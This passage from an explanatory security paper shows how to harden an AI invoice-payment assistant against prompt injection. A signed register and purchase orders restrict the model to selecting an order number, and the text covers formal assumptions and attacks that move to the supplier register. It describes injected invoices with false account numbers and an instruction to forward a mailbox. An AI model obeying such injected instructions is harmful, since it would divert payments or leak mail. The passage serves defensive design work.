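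The paper acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with a reference agent. If the normal task tells an outsider whether a guess at a secret is correct, the test accepts an injection that reveals the whole secret at once, because the outsider could already have told any two secrets apart with the right guess. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) describes a related condition, robust declassification, under which an attacker who interferes cannot learn more than one who only observes.

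*Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one sender, recipient and message, and allows it only once. That stops an agent from reusing an approval for other data, but the paper does not claim that the system controls what the recipient does after a correct release. The company has to decide which facts may go to a sink that outsiders can observe, because a monitor that never examines the message cannot tell a secret from a harmless comment (Proposition 1).

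#### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

An outside reviewer should be able to read the specification and assumptions and rerun the proof. seL4's proofs allow this, and a separate small program can check them, so a reviewer need not trust the large tool that helped write them. The proof behind *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* has about 31,600 lines, far more than most people would read, but a computer can check every step.

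The reviewer also needs evidence that the company runs the system the proof describes. Some seL4 features are unavailable in verified configurations, so if a company enables one, the full proof no longer covers its system. For the payment gateway, the evidence would include the exact program and its settings, a list of everyone who can change either, and a record of where the bank credential is stored.

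### Three kinds of task

How much a company can prove depends on which decisions the task leaves to untrusted data.

In the simplest tasks, the user fixes both the targets and the values. Dana might write, "Pay 4,800 euros to the account we have on record for this supplier." The payment needs nothing from an email, so the agent can fully satisfy noninterference. An attacker can succeed only if an assumption fails, for example if the record is wrong.

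Other tasks let untrusted data choose from an authenticated list. For example, an invoice might tell the assistant which of the company's open orders to pay. The company can rule out payments that are not on the list, but the invoice's sender still influences which orders the assistant pays and when. This is acceptable only if the company would accept every possible selection. Each payment might be legitimate on its own, but paying 40 suppliers on the same day could empty the account.

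Tasks that require open-ended judgement on unverified claims are much harder. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to read complaints and refund the customers who deserve it. There is no list of who deserves a refund, and a dishonest complaint can have the same text as an honest one. Under Theorem A.1, a policy that cannot distinguish them must either pay some dishonest customers or refuse some honest ones. A cap can limit the refunds, but it is impossible to prove that each one is deserved.

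A company can sometimes move a task from the third group to the second by creating a better record. If the refund depends on whether a parcel arrived, the courier's signed delivery record can replace the customer's claim, and the task is then as secure as that record.

### The invoice assistant rebuilt

Dana's original request is in the third group, because the assistant has to judge whether an emailed invoice is genuine. The company can move it to the second group by keeping two sets of records. A signed supplier register lists one bank account for each supplier, and two employees must sign every change. A signed purchase order states what the company ordered, from whom and at what price, and the warehouse adds a signed receipt when the goods arrive.

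The model still reads the invoices, but it can submit only an order number. A short conventional program does the rest:

```python
def pay(order_number):
    order = signed_orders.get(order_number)
    supplier = signed_register.get(order.supplier_id)
    require(order.approved and order.goods_received and not order.paid)
    order.mark_paid()
    submit_payment(supplier.account, order.amount)
```

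The two `get` calls accept only current records with valid signatures. The program must check an order and mark it as paid in one indivisible step, or two copies of the same invoice could both pass. Only this program holds the bank credential.

Let *O*(*x*) be the set of approved, delivered and unpaid orders, and let *S*(*x*, *u*) be the orders the model selects from it after reading the mail. The program's payments are then

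$$A(x, u) = \{\, (\mathrm{account}(o), \mathrm{amount}(o)) : o \in S(x, u) \,\}, \qquad S(x, u) \subseteq O(x)$$

The endorsed value is the selection *S*. With 12 open orders, an attacker who fully controlled the model could choose among 2¹² = 4,096 selections, but each would contain only payments that the company owes. A daily limit on total payments would prevent the attacker from triggering them all at once.

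The design closes one precisely defined class of attack. No text that an outsider sends to the assistant can cause a payment to an account other than the registered one, for an amount other than the ordered one, or for an order that is unapproved, undelivered or already paid. This holds under five assumptions:

- Every payment goes through the program, and nothing else can use the bank credential.
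- The program, the signature checks and the systems they run on work correctly.
- The signing keys are secret.
- The register, orders and receipts are correct.
- Neither the assistant nor anyone outside the company can change those records.

In case B, the false account number has no effect, because the program never receives it. If an approved supplier bills 6,800 euros for goods ordered at 4,800, the company pays 4,800. An instruction to forward Dana's mailbox also fails if the assistant has no tool for sending mail.

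The design gives up some convenience. Bills without a purchase order, such as one for an emergency repair, have to go to a person. If a supplier changes banks, payments go to its old account until someone updates the register. An outsider can still influence when payments are made, for example by sending an early invoice with a genuine order number or by confusing the model so that it overlooks an invoice. The company might accept those effects, but the claim of closure does not cover them.

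Nobody has proved or tested this sketch. The payment program is short enough that a proof is realistic, but its trusted base also includes the databases, the signature software and the operating system. The fourth assumption is the hardest to establish, because no proof about software can show that an employee entered the right account number.

#### The register as the next target

A fraudster who can no longer change an account through an invoice will try to change it in the register. They might email the company from the supplier's real mailbox and ask it to update the supplier's bank details. An honest supplier could send the same email, so the employees who maintain the register now face the choice that the assistant faced in case B.

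A successful attack on the register also does more damage than the altered invoice, which diverted one payment of 4,800 euros. If the supplier bills that amount every week and nobody notices the false entry for six weeks, the company loses 28,800 euros, even though the program follows its specification for every payment.

Suppliers rarely change banks, so the company can protect the register more thoroughly than it could protect every invoice. For each change, it can use the phone call and payment delay described earlier, notify the supplier's other contacts, and have a second employee check the result before signing.

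These checks are much less effective if the assistant drafts register changes from incoming emails and employees approve the drafts out of habit. The orders and receipts need similar protection, because a fraudster could register a fake supplier and persuade someone to approve an order from it.
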